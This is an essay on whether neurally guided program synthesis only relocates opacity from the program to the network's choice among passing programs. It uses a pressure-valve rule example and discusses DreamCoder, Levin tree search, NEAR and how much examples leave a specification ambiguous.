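# Relocated Opacity in Neurally Guided Program Synthesis

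## Neural guidance and the claim that opacity only moves

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a computer program that meets a specification, which may be a handful of input-output examples, a set of tests or a logical formula. Classical synthesisers relied on logic and systematic search. Many current ones add a neural network, the guidance model, which proposes candidate programs or sets the order in which the search tries them. The resulting program is ordinary code that a person can read, but the guidance model consists of a great many numerical weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why one program was chosen over another.

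This mixture complicates judging the safety of such a system. Readable code looks like a clear improvement on a neural network that makes the decisions itself. A sceptic can reply with the claim of relocated opacity, which is that the lack of interpretability has only moved from the final program to the choice among programs.

*Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) illustrates the improvement with two black boxes, each of which works out a program from a user's constraints. The first outputs the program, which is synthesis. The second does not reveal the program and only returns answers to the user's inputs, which is program *induction* and closer to what a modern deep-learning model does. Users have some hope of establishing when a program is correct if they have the program itself, but much less if they see only its answers.

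### Searching for a valve rule

Suppose an engineer wants a rule that shuts a valve when the pressure in a pipe becomes dangerous. The rule sees three pressure readings in order of time. The engineer supplies four cases as the specification:

| First | Middle | Last | Wanted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 62 | 65 | leave open |
| 70 | 78 | 85 | shut |
| 75 | 82 | 90 | shut |
| 50 | 55 | 58 | leave open |

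A synthesiser also needs a language, which is a set of building blocks and ways to combine them. A very small language might contain six quantities (the first, middle and last readings, the highest, the lowest and the mean), the difference between any two of these in either order, and a "greater than" comparison with a whole number from 0 to 100. That makes 36 quantities and 101 thresholds, so there are 3,636 rules with a single comparison. A computer can try them all almost instantly. If a rule may join two comparisons with "and" or "or", there are about 26 million ways to write one. With three comparisons there are about 192 billion, and each further comparison multiplies the total by roughly 7,000.

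This growth is exponential even in a very small language, and with loops and functions the space of programs has no upper limit. *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search* (2021) treats the ability to handle this growth as what separates a useful synthesiser from one that can only find trivial programs.

Logic helps to some extent, because a synthesiser can discard whole families of programs that provably cannot meet the specification. But Chaudhuri points out in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a 2025 survey of the field, that this works poorly when the specification is loose. Four valve cases, for example, rule out very little in advance. So researchers train a network on many synthesis problems until it can guess from a new specification what the program probably looks like.

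In the usual design, the network builds a program one token (one symbol or word of code) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole program. The learned prior is the set of probabilities that the guidance model gives to programs before anything has checked them. "Prior" here means before the check, so these probabilities may already depend on the examples in the specification.

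A program found with neural guidance must still satisfy the specification. In *Lecture 22* of a course on program synthesis, Solar-Lezama names this as one way program synthesis differs from natural language processing. The most probable program is not good enough if it fails the specification, so the distribution only steers the search for one that passes. A common method is beam search, which keeps the *k* most probable partial programs, extends each by one token, and repeats. It is slow because a beam of 100 needs 100 runs of the network for every token, while simple unguided methods can go through millions of distinct candidates in a few seconds. Neural guidance of this kind is therefore worthwhile only if the network is accurate enough to put the right program near the top of a very short list. The guidance model is there to influence the result, so one that spread its probability evenly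 would slow the search for no benefit.

### The case for a readable program

*Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example of the hybrid and states directly what its builders hope for. The system learns small artificial languages from examples. In one task, the examples pair commands in nonsense words with rows of coloured circles, and the system must find a program that consists of an ordered list of rewrite rules. For example, one rule might turn "dax" into red, and another might swap the order of the phrases on either side of "kiki".

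The network, or "proposer", samples a candidate rule list *G*. A symbolic procedure, the "checker", runs *G* on every example input *x* and compares the result with the wanted output *y*. If *G*(*x*) = *y* for all the examples, the search stops and returns *G*. Otherwise the network samples again. On the nonsense-word task, the system tested about 35 candidates a second for at most 30 seconds, so it covered up to about a thousand programs in a far larger space.

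The checker improved accuracy because the network's first guess was often wrong and the checker rejected it. On SCAN, a benchmark for translating simple English commands into sequences of actions, the full system scored 100% on all four ways of dividing the data. The same network without the search, writing out the most likely token at each step, never scored above 13.3%. On the nonsense-word task that earlier researchers had set for human volunteers, the full system scored 98.75% and the network without the search scored 37.5%.

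Nye and colleagues expect this design to have two advantages over purely neural systems. It should be more robust to bad guesses by the network, because the checker can test whether each proposal fits the examples. It should also be more interpretable, because people can study a wrong program to find the error. They conjecture that both advantages "could lead to better safety and security" in industrial or consumer products, but their experiments measured accuracy rather than safety or security.

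Chaudhuri makes a similar case for the field at large, citing reliability, interpretability and verifiability. One can interpret a model written as a program by reading its code step by step. The survey's example is a program that labels the behaviour of laboratory mice in video. It labels a "sniff" if two mice are close together or if their accelerations differ little. Its accuracy is 0.87, against 0.89 for a recurrent neural network, a small loss for a model whose reasoning a biologist can dispute. The methods that prove properties of software work best on programs that are small or split into separately checkable parts, and neural networks are generally neither. Chaudhuri does list writing the right specification as one of the two big open challenges, and the sceptic's objection applies there.

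### The relocation argument

Here are four rules from the little valve language, with what each would do on three new sets of readings:

| Shut the valve if | 95, 95, 95 | 84, 78, 70 | 60, 70, 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the last reading is above 80 | shut | open | shut |
| the highest reading is above 80 | shut | shut | shut |
| the mean is above 75 | shut | shut | open |
| the rise from first to last is above 10 | open | open | shut |

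All four rules agree with all four of the engineer's cases, so each is a passing program, a candidate that meets the specification. But no two of them behave alike. Each column of the table is a distinguishing input, one on which at least two passing programs give different outputs. The fourth rule would leave the valve open at a steady 95.

In a design like that of Nye and colleagues, the engineer gets the first program found that passes the check. Suppose the network samples the four rules with probabilities of 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, in the order of the table, and the other 90% of its samples fail. The system then returns the first rule 40% of the time, the second 30%, the third 20% and the fourth 10%. In general, it returns passing program *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* divided by the sum of *p* over all passing programs. The check removes the programs that fail but doesn't change the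 relative odds of the others, which the network set.

The sceptic's argument can now take a stricter form.

1. A person can read the final program and work out what it does on any input.
2. The specification usually leaves several passing programs, and these give different outputs on some inputs that it does not cover.
3. Among the passing programs, the learned prior largely determines which one the system returns.
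4. Nobody can read in the guidance model why it gives one program a higher probability than another.

On inputs that the specification does not cover, the system's behaviour therefore depends on a choice whose reasons nobody can read, so the opacity has moved from the program to that choice.

No single work appears to set out this whole argument, though its parts are easy to find. Premise 1 is the optimists' own claim. The appendix of Nye and colleagues supports premise 2. They observed that with too few examples, several rule lists often fit, and some of these fail on new queries. They also found that with 50 or more examples, the chance of failing any query fell below 1%. How much premise 2 matters therefore depends on the specification.

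Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) make a claim similar to premise 4 in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. They discuss systems in which a network turns raw data into symbols and a logical procedure reasons over the symbols. They write that an explanation of the reasoning is faithful to the logical part but does not by itself explain how the network produced its symbols. The relocation argument requires replacing "symbols" with "programs", a step they do not take. They also mention research that tries to trace the computation inside networks, so premise 4 is best read as being about present methods.

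The same paper illustrates why passing a check can mean little. A driving system must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Since both call for the same action, it may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, and every decision in training will still be correct. If the learned concepts are then used in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must stop for people, the confusion becomes dangerous. The valve example has the same problem because the last reading is also the highest in all four cases, so the specification doesn't distinguish those two rules.

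Premise 3 depends the most on engineering. The learned prior determines the final choice of program only if nothing else does. Someone chose the language, and if it could not express a difference between readings, the search could never have produced the fourth rule. Chaudhuri describes such a choice of language as a human user's written preference among hypotheses. A designer can also add a ranking rule that picks one program when several pass, such as "take the shortest". The network may still determine which programs the search reaches, but people can then inspect part of the selection.

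The argument mixes the question of what the program does with the question of why the system chose it over the others. Premises 1 and 2 concern the first question, since anyone can work out where the four written rules differ. Premises 3 and 4 concern the second, as does the conclusion. To show that readable code brings no gain in safety, the argument would need a further premise, which looks false. An engineer who reads "rise above 10" can see that a steady 95 leaves the valve open, and can reject the rule without knowing anything about the network. With an end-to-end neural controller, the engineer would have had to stumble on the case by testing. The claim that opacity "only" moves is therefore too strong.

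Philosophers of science have long drawn a version of this distinction, between the "context of discovery", where people look for ideas worth pursuing, and the "context of justification", where they establish whether an idea is right. Duede (2022) applies it to neural networks in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, arguing that opacity does harm chiefly in the context of justification. One of Duede's cases comes from knot theory. Mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from geometric ones. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and a sensitivity analysis indicated which three geometric quantities mattered most. The mathematicians used this finding to form a conjecture and then set about proving it in the ordinary way. The justification did not depend on the network's accuracy or its inner workings.

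The forum post *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* makes the point more simply by comparing mathematical proofs with chess moves. We can trust a proof without trusting the mathematician because we can check it, but to trust a chess move we must either trust the player or be good at chess.

Whether Duede's defence applies to a synthesised program depends on how much the independent check covers. If the engineer can state exactly when the valve must shut and establish that the rule complies, the rule is like the proof, and its origin does not matter. If the only check is the four cases, only the network's output supports choosing "last reading" over "highest reading". The defence does not extend to that choice, because it requires a justification by means distinct from those that produced the idea, and here there is none.

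*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) disputes premise 4 directly, claiming that the learning process is transparent as well as the program. In its method, LLM-PV, a language model proposes programs and a procedure verifies them against labelled data. Each run returns a trace of the proposed candidates and their errors. In the paper's example, GPT-5 had to find a rule separating prime numbers from others, given 100 examples with 100-digit inputs. The trace starts with simple tests on the digits, moves on to the structure of remainders and ends with Miller–Rabin, a standard primality test. Such a trace helps an auditor see which candidates came up and which errors counted against them, but it may not show why the model proposed those candidates or what it would have done with two that had equal errors.

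### Whether readable code is understood code

The discussion so far has assumed Premise 1, but it has critics too. The best-known exchange began with Wentworth (2022), *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Wentworth's example is a textbook causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these wets the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The mathematics doesn't use the words, so replacing "season" and "sprinkler" with random strings leaves the model unchanged, though it looks much less clear. Wentworth argues that interpretability means connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world, and that a label doesn't make that connection. On this view, checking that a node labelled "tree" really tracks trees is as hard as checking it for a neuron.

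Several replies defended structured models. A program synthesis researcher cited existing methods that approximate a trained black-box model with a decision tree, whose decisions a reader can trace back through the branches. Another commenter doubted that this would help with a tree big enough to imitate GPT-3. The researcher answered that being able to trace decisions at all was already an improvement on neural networks, and that the same complaint applied to any large piece of software. Someone who works on probabilistic programming distinguished *structural* interpretability from *naming* interpretability. In practice, people design the space of possible programs so that the pieces and their combinations make sense to humans, and this structure remains even when the variable names are poor.

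Wentworth accepted the comparison with software but argued that large programs written by people are also uninterpretable, because their variables stop matching what they supposedly represent. Many ordinary bugs, he said, are of this kind. He added that for a given size the problem is much worse when a machine generates the system. That remark applies to synthesised programs more than to almost anything else in the thread. It also concedes part of the argument, as someone pointed out in a further reply, because if the problem comes in degrees then some systems are less interpretable than others.

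Much of the remaining disagreement was about size. One reviewer agreed with the post but thought its title was too strong. If a structured model needs 5 parameters where a neural network needs 5,000, it is obviously easier to interpret, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in any useful sense. Defenders of structured models pointed to large systems that people build and maintain, such as game engines and epidemic simulators. The sceptics replied that a program with a general understanding of the world would be vastly more complicated.

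In the valve example, the defenders clearly have the stronger argument. The rule is one line long, and the engineer can inspect the sensor wiring that gives "last reading" its meaning. The only part of Wentworth's worry that remains is that the sensor may be faulty. The worry grows when the pieces of the language no longer come from people, as in DreamCoder, a system that adds functions it creates to its library.

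There is also evidence that fairly short programs can be hard to understand. FunSearch is a system in which a language model proposes variations on a program and an evolutionary search keeps the ones that score well. Its developers presented the readability of the results as a benefit. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) disputes this after examining such programs for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible. The researchers could easily read the scoring formula of one evolved program, c14, but they had to run the program and watch what it did to work out how it packs. They cite a stricter standard from earlier work, under which a method is interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Any of the four valve rules meets that standard after a few seconds of arithmetic, whereas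 understanding c14 took experiments even with the complete source code.

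## Finding where the network decides

Premise 3 of the relocation argument was that the learned prior largely determines which passing program the system returns. This is true of some designs but not others, so a reviewer has to follow a candidate program through the particular system, from the step that proposes it to the step that returns or discards it, and note every step that uses the network's output.

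If replacing the network at one of these steps with a differently trained one, while keeping everything else the same, could make the system return a different program, then the network controls part of the result at that step.

### Five roles for the guidance model

Suppose a computer tries all 3,636 valve rules that contain a single comparison and keeps every rule that passes the engineer's four cases. It then picks one by a written criterion: prefer the last reading to anything else, then take the lowest threshold. Here the network *orders a search whose result a readable rule picks*. It may have put promising rules first, but a different network would lead to the same rule.

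Most systems can't check every program, and many stop at the first one that passes. In those systems, the network determines which program is returned by setting the order of the search. *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search* covers designs of this sort, in which a network assigns probabilities to the grammar of the programming language and a conventional search uses them to go through programs. Poor predictions slow such a search but leave it sound (any program it returns meets the specification) and complete (it will eventually find a passing program if the language contains one). Neither property determines which passing program is returned, so two sound and complete searches guided by different networks could return valve rules that disagree at a steady 95.

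The search procedure determines how strongly the network's probabilities affect the result. Repeated sampling returned the four valve rules 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, in proportion to their probabilities. Heap Search, a method from the same paper, goes through programs from the most probable to the least, so it would return the first rule every time. The paper's other method, SQRT Sampling, draws programs in proportion to the square root of their probability, which wastes fewer draws on repeats of the most probable programs. It would return the four rules about 33%, 28%, 23% and 16% of the time.

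In another design, the network *ranks the passing programs* after the search has collected several. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) mentions earlier methods that do this for reasoning problems, where a language model produces several complete solutions and a score from a language model selects one. A more thorough search doesn't protect against a poor choice by the network, because the network chooses after the search. But the network can only choose from the collected programs, and a reviewer can ask to see all of them.

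The network may also *write the only candidate*, as it does when someone asks a language model once for a valve rule. Many systems add a revision loop. *Chemical classification program synthesis using generative artificial intelligence* describes a language model that writes a program to decide whether a molecule belongs to a chemical class, then revises it based on a score. For one class, the first attempt scored 0.89 and later versions, all of which the project publishes, gradually improved on it, with one setback. The model wrote every version, so the score could only be used to reject what the model had written, as with the verifier in LLM-PV. The study also compared models, much as in the thought experiment above, and the more powerful ones typically wrote longer and more complex programs.

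Finally, the network may *also write the specification or tests*. Suppose the engineer asks a language model for a valve rule and a set of tests. If the model takes "dangerous" to mean a fast rise, it may write "rise above 10" and a test suite in which every dangerous case rises fast. The rule passes every test, but no test covers a steady reading of 95. In the other roles, changing the network doesn't change the specification, but here it could change what counts as passing. A person can read the tests and catch the mistake, provided they know the network wrote them.

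### DreamCoder step by step

One system can combine several of these roles. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural search order and a readable ranking rule, and it takes some care to see how much the search order affects the ranking. The system learns from a family of related tasks, typically 100 to 200, such as editing text or drawing figures, by repeating a cycle of three phases.

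In the *wake* phase, the system tries to solve tasks. Here *x* is a task, *ρ* is a program, and *L* is the library, the set of functions the system uses to build programs.

1. The network reads the task and gives every program a probability *Q*(*ρ* | *x*).
2. The search goes through programs in decreasing order of *Q* until it runs out of time.
3. The system runs each program to find the likelihood *P*(*x* | *ρ*). For a task that consists of input-output examples, this is 1 if the program gets them all right and 0 otherwise.
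4. It stores up to five programs, those with the highest value of

*P*(*ρ* | *x*, *L*) ∝ *P*(*x* | *ρ*) · *P*(*ρ* | *L*).

The network's *Q* doesn't appear in this formula. Since all passing programs have a likelihood of 1, the library prior *P*(*ρ* | *L*) alone ranks them. Each library function has a weight, and a program's prior is roughly the product of the weights of the functions it uses. If every weight were 1/20, a program with three functions would score 1/8,000 and one with five would score 1/3,200,000. A person can redo this calculation by hand. If the search could cover every program, replacing the network would leave the five stored programs unchanged.

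The *abstraction* phase improves the library. It looks for the *L* that maximises

*P*(*L*) · ∏<sub>*x*</sub> max *P*(*x* | *ρ*) · *P*(*ρ* | *L*),

where the maximum runs over different ways of writing the program already found for task *x*, and *P*(*L*) favours small libraries. In effect, the system adds a function if doing so shortens the stored programs by more than it lengthens the library. For example, programs that double every number in a list and programs that subtract one from every number share a hidden step, "apply a function to each element". DreamCoder rewrote the programs to expose that step and added it. Such additions make a huge difference to what the search can reach. With its learned library, the system sorted a list using five function calls, and found the program in under ten minutes. The same program in the original language needs 32 calls, which a brute-force search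 would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find.

In the *dreaming* phase, the system trains the network. Half of the training problems are tasks it has solved, and the other half are "fantasies", which it makes by running random programs assembled from the library. For each problem, the network learns to predict the program that scores best under the wake-phase formula. *Q* is thus meant to approximate that readable rule, but it is still a neural network.

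### What a time limit leaves out

The readable rule can only compare programs that the search has reached. Suppose the library prior gives "highest reading above 80" a probability of 1/1,000 and "last reading above 80" a probability of 1/2,000, so the rule ranks "highest" first. If *Q* places "last" 3,000th in the queue and "highest" five-millionth, and time runs out after a million programs, the system will store "last". Someone who reads only the ranking rule would conclude that "last" was chosen for its simplicity, although the search never reached "highest".

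DreamCoder's results on a text-editing test suggest that such cutoffs matter in practice. After training, DreamCoder solved 79.6% of 108 problems within ten minutes each, and 84.3% with an hour and eight processors per problem. The language already contained solutions to the five additional problems.

Leaving programs out is often harmless. The expressions 1 + (1 + 1) and (1 + 1) + 1 belong to the same behavioural class, a set of programs that give the same output on every input, so a search gains nothing by trying both. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the paper, trained the network to put all its probability on one member of such a class. With the best of four training set-ups, 97.9% of the sampled programs grouped their additions to the right. Other random starting weights led to grouping on the left. The direction is arbitrary and does not affect any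 output.

Another of the four set-ups went wrong because the network could raise or lower the probability of each function only for the program as a whole. To avoid pointlessly adding 0, it had to stop using 0 altogether, even in programs that need it. The better set-up let the probability of 0 depend on the function that would receive it, so the network could rule out 0 in additions and allow it elsewhere. A reviewer would therefore want to know whether the programs a network neglects are duplicates of the ones it favours or behave differently.

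The network also affects the readable rule more slowly, through the library. The prior depends on the library, which depends on the programs found in the wake phase, which in turn depend on *Q*. Ellis and colleagues observed that runs with the network ended with deeper libraries (more layers of functions built on earlier functions) than runs without it. In one task, the system had to write a pattern describing five prices in dollars, such as 5.70 and 2.80. The full system's pattern had one digit before the point and one digit and a 0 after it. The version without the network allowed any number of digits before the point, and generated 873.30 as a further example. Both patterns fit the five prices. Removing the network therefore changed the result selected under the readable rule, but the version without it had also built its own library, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the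 search order from that of the library.

Recording the value of *Q* at which the search stopped would help. The search goes through programs in decreasing order of *Q*, so this value separates the programs it tried from those it did not reach. An engineer who wonders about "highest reading above 80" can compute that program's *Q* and see whether it was ever a candidate for the ranking rule.

### Levin tree search and its bound

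That boundary is known only after the run, but Levin tree search gives a limit that an engineer can calculate beforehand for any particular program. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) developed the method for puzzles and tested it on 1,000 levels of the box-pushing game Sokoban, but it works for any sequence of choices. The root of the tree is an empty program, and each branch adds one choice. A policy, here the guidance model, gives each branch a probability, and the product of the probabilities along a path is the probability *π*(*n*) of the node *n* at its end. The search expands a node by testing it and, if it isn't a solution, adding its branches to the queue.

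Orseau and colleagues prove that a search that always expands the most probable node first may never find a solution, even when one exists. Suppose the first choice leads to two branches, each with probability 1/2. One branch goes on forever with only one option at each step, so every node on it keeps a probability of 1/2. If every solution is on the other branch and has a probability of 1/4 or less, the search will follow the endless branch and never reach a solution.

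Levin tree search avoids this by taking depth into account. It always expands the node with the lowest cost, where

cost(*n*) = depth(*n*) / *π*(*n*).

The cost of a long chain now rises with every step, so the search eventually turns to other branches. The number of expansions needed to reach a solution is at most the cost of the lowest-cost solution.

To prove the bound, let *c* be the cost of the cheapest solution. Every node that the search expands before reaching it costs at most *c*. A tip of the tree explored so far with probability *π* therefore has a depth of at most *πc*, so at most *πc* nodes lie on the path to it. The probabilities of all the tips add up to at most 1, because each node divides its probability among its branches, so the paths contain at most *c* nodes in total.

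A valve rule with a single comparison takes four choices: to use one comparison, to use a plain reading instead of a difference, which reading to use, and the threshold. Suppose a guidance model gives "last reading above 80" a probability of 1/500 and "highest reading above 80" a probability of 1/50,000. The costs are then

- last reading: 4 / (1/500) = 2,000
- highest reading: 4 / (1/50,000) = 200,000.

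If no other passing rule comes first, the search returns "last reading" within 2,000 expansions and stops before it reaches "highest reading". The engineer might tell it to collect every passing rule it finds within 100,000 expansions instead. Even then, it might not reach "highest reading", which could take up to 200,000 expansions to find.

Both rules have the same depth, so the hundredfold gap in search effort comes entirely from the network. Depth is the readable part of the formula, but it has little effect, since a rule twice as deep needs only twice the probability to get the same bound. The bound limits search time, but it is useful only if the network assigns the desired program a high enough probability.

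The guarantee weakens further when a language model supplies the policy. Pendurkar and Sharon apply Levin tree search to reasoning problems, where each branch is a "thought", meaning a coherent piece of text. There are too many possible thoughts to list, so their method samples a few at each node and ignores the rest. They prove a similar bound, but it covers only the sampled branches. If the model gives the right first thought a probability of 1% and the system samples five, there is a 95% chance that this thought never enters the tree, in which case no search budget, however large, will find it.

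Their algorithm also differs from the original in when it checks solutions, which changes the network's role. Orseau and colleagues' search tests whether a node is a solution before stopping. The version for language models returns the first line of reasoning that the model finishes, and an evaluator judges its validity only afterwards, so the model in effect writes the only candidate.

### Guidance that changes only the speed

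There is a way to use a network in a search without letting it affect the choice at all, at least in theory. Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, present NEAR, the method that found the "sniff" program for mice. NEAR looks for the program that minimises

*s*(*α*) + *ζ*(*α*, *θ*),

where *α* is the structure of the program and *θ* the numbers in it. The structural cost *s* adds up a fixed charge for each piece of code, and *ζ* is the program's error on the data. This is a readable preference that people can adjust. When Shah and colleagues multiplied the structural cost by 8, they got a short program that detected a sniff from where in the cage the mice were. With the ordinary weight they got a longer one that also used the animals' speed and the distance between them, and its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections,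 rose from 0.22 to 0.46. A reader can see why each program won, although the short one was plainly a poor detector.

The search starts from an empty program and fills in one piece at a time. For each partial program *u*, NEAR puts neural networks into the unwritten parts, trains the combined program and uses its error as the heuristic *h*(*u*), an estimate of the remaining cost. NEAR searches with A\*, a standard algorithm that always expands the partial program with the lowest *g*(*u*) + *h*(*u*), where *g*(*u*) is the cost of the code written so far. The search stops when the program with the lowest sum is complete.

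The guarantee depends on *h* being *admissible*, which means it never overestimates the remaining cost. Suppose a complete program with a cost of 3.2 is at the front of the queue. Every partial program behind it has an estimated total of at least 3.2, and its true total can't be lower than an admissible estimate. So none of them can lead to a lower-cost program, and A\* can stop. This holds for any admissible heuristic, wherever it comes from. A better one lets the search skip more partial programs, but the cost of the returned program is the same.

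Now suppose the best program costs 3.0, but the network's overestimate for one of its partial versions puts the total at 3.5. The program costing 3.2 reaches the front of the queue first, and A\* returns it without completing the better one.

Even with an admissible heuristic, A\* guarantees only that it returns a program with the lowest cost. "Last reading above 80" and "highest reading above 80" are equally long and both make no errors on the four cases, so they tie. The network influences the order in which A\* expands candidates, and that order may determine which of the two it returns. To prevent this, the engineer can let the search run until it has found every program with the lowest cost, and then apply a written tie-break.

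NEAR's heuristic *h* should be nearly admissible, because a sufficiently flexible network can imitate any code that might fill the gap. Its error should therefore be no higher than that of the best completion, and *h* leaves out the complexity penalty for the unwritten code. But a real network may not be flexible enough, training may stop short of the lowest error, and the data are only a sample. Shah and colleagues therefore assume only that *h* overestimates by at most *ε*, and prove that the cost of the returned program is then at most *ε* above that of the best one. The network can still influence the choice among programs within that margin. If *ε* is larger than the penalty for an extra piece of code, the network may determine whether the search returns a simpler or a more complicated program. The proof takes *ε* as given and provides no way to find it for a particular trained network.

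The experiments hint that the margin is not negligible. Shah and colleagues combined NEAR with A\* and with a second search method that has the same guarantee. On one mouse task, the programs from A\* had an average depth of 2.7 and those from the other method 1.3. This shows that the details of the search affected which programs came out, but it doesn't measure *ε*, because depth isn't the same as cost and each average comes from three runs.

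Overestimates can be measured directly in puzzles, where the true remaining cost is sometimes known. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A*, trained networks on simplified versions of the Rubik's Cube, for which tables list the exact distance from every position to the solution. With ordinary training, the networks overestimated between 0.2% and 15% of positions. A training method that penalises overestimates cut this to between 3 in 10 million and 9 in 100,000, though in three of the four versions the estimates also became lower on average and so gave weaker guidance. They also prove that the solution found is longer than the shortest one by at most the largest overestimate along the best path. Overestimates elsewhere do no harm, since they only steer the search away from positions it doesn't need to visit. No table of exact distances exists for program synthesis,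 where the true remaining cost of a partial program is what the search has to discover.

One might instead measure the largest overestimate on a sample and subtract it from every prediction. Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, does this for several puzzles and reports no observed violations in the tests, but acknowledges that this is no guarantee for positions outside the sample. The correction can also be too small, because it compares each prediction with the number of moves used to scramble the puzzle, which can exceed the true distance to the solution. If nine moves produce a position that is five moves from the solution and the network predicts eight, the method misses an overestimate of three.

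A system like NEAR has a safer option. After the network has helped it find a program with total cost *C*, the system can ignore the network's estimates and expand every partial program whose written code costs less than *C*. Errors can't be negative, so the cost of the code already written is never more than the total cost of the finished program. If this search finds nothing better, the original program is optimal, even if the network's estimates were wrong. The extra search may take far longer than the original one, and it is practical only when the language is small or the cost assigned to code is high.

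The table lists what the network controls in each role and what a reviewer should ask to see.

| Role of the network | What it controls | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a complete search; a readable rule picks the result | Speed, and any ties that the rule leaves open | Evidence that the search was complete; the tie-break |
| Orders a search with a time limit; a readable rule picks the result | Speed, and which programs the rule gets to compare | The point at which the search stopped |
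| Orders a search that stops at the first passing program | Which passing program the system returns | The network's probabilities for known alternatives |
| Ranks the passing programs | Which program wins among those collected | The whole collection |
| Writes the only candidate | The whole program, subject to any check | Candidates from another source |
| Also writes the specification or tests | The program and what counts as passing | The origin of each test, and a person's review of it |

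## Measuring how much the specification leaves open

After finding where the network chooses among the passing programs, a reviewer still needs to know how much that choice can change the outputs. In a small language, the reviewer can measure this by counting.

### Counting behaviours instead of programs

The number of passing programs is a poor measure because many programs do the same thing. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (Kudasov, 2026) uses a language that builds expressions from *x*, 0 and 1 with addition and multiplication. The several thousand expressions up to three levels deep give only a few dozen different sets of results on the example inputs.

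Every expression in this language amounts to a polynomial whose coefficients are non-negative whole numbers. If the only example is that the input 2 must give 4, four such polynomials fit: the constant 4, *x* + 2, 2*x* and *x*². Each can be written in infinitely many ways, but all these expressions fall into just four behavioural classes. A second example, in which 3 must give 9, leaves only *x*².

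If the passing programs fall into *N* behavioural classes, picking one class takes log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally large groups. The network's choice therefore determines at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits of behaviour, which is 2 bits after the first example and none after the second. It may determine fewer, because a ranking rule or another part of the system may also narrow the choice. When *N* is 1, opaque guidance cannot affect the outputs of a passing program, however large the network is.

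*N* depends on both the language and the examples. If the language includes subtraction, the expression *x*² + (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) also fits both examples, but it gives 18 instead of 16 when *x* is 4. Multiplying the extra term by other whole numbers gives infinitely many further classes.

The four valve rules are four classes, so choosing among them settles 2 bits. Two well-chosen inputs can do the same:

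| Shut the valve if | 70, 95, 72 | 60, 85, 62 |
|---|---|---|
| the last reading is above 80 | open | open |
| the highest reading is above 80 | shut | shut |
| the mean is above 75 | shut | open |
| the rise from first to last is above 10 | open | open |

If the engineer wants the valve shut for the input 70, 95, 72, only the "highest" and "mean" rules remain, and the input 60, 85, 62 distinguishes them. If the engineer wants it open, the steady 95 input from earlier distinguishes "last" from "rise".

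The choice matters for safety because the readings 70, 95, 72 show a pressure spike that has subsided. The "last reading" rule uses only the 72, so it leaves the valve open. That may be fine for a pipe that tolerates brief surges, but if a moment at 95 can crack a weld, the valve should shut. The engineer's four original cases don't show which kind of pipe this is.

These four rules are only a small part of what the specification allows. Of the 3,636 rules with a single comparison, 145 pass the four cases. For example, "last reading above" passes with any of the 20 thresholds from 65 to 84. No two of the 145 behave alike, so the specification leaves about 7.2 bits open, not counting longer rules. If the engineer answers "shut" for both new inputs, 70 rules remain.

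The measure weights every difference equally, so a threshold of 81 instead of 80 counts as much as a failure to react to spikes. A reviewer should therefore ask for some of the inputs on which the classes disagree, as well as the number of bits, to see whether any disagreement could hurt someone.

### How much real examples leave open

The published measurements mostly count programs or ambiguous sets of examples, not behavioural classes. They come from programming by example, where the specification is a few input-output pairs.

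In *Programming Not Only by Example*, Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017) gave their synthesiser one example for each of 14 small exercises, such as finding the median of a list, except for one exercise that had two. They then counted the matching programs that were no longer than the intended one. Only the median exercise had more than 1,000 matches, with 1,663, although the paper describes hundreds or thousands. Half of the exercises had fewer than 30, and the lowest count was 2. The 1,663 programs form at most 1,663 equivalence classes, or 10.7 bits, and fewer if some are equivalent.

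Adding examples makes a specification less ambiguous, and so does varying them. In *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example*, Clymo, Manukian and colleagues (2019) studied sets of five examples for short programs that process lists of numbers. They counted a set as ambiguous if they found a program that matched all five examples and was no longer than the original, but was not equivalent to it. They compared four ways of generating the examples. When they drew inputs at random from a range that was certain to be valid, 15% of the sets were ambiguous. When a constraint solver picked inputs that made the steps of the program behave in varied ways, 4% were. The other two methods gave 6%. These figures are probably too low, since the search ignored longer programs.

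In the worst group, alternatives shorter than the original made up 12 of the 15 percentage points, so choosing the shortest program would have missed the intended one in at least 12% of the sets. For 9 of the 15 points, the alternative was the original without a part that had no visible effect on the five examples. This kind of error is worrying for a safety rule, because a step that handles a broken sensor looks redundant if the sensors work in every example.

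### Ranking rules

Commercial systems for programming by example have to accept a large *N*, because users won't type in dozens of examples. FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature that learns to reformat text, relies on a ranking function. Such functions order the matching programs by how likely they are to be what the user meant (Gulwani, Pathak and colleagues, *Quantitative Programming by Examples*, 2019). Developers tune them so that users need as few examples as possible.

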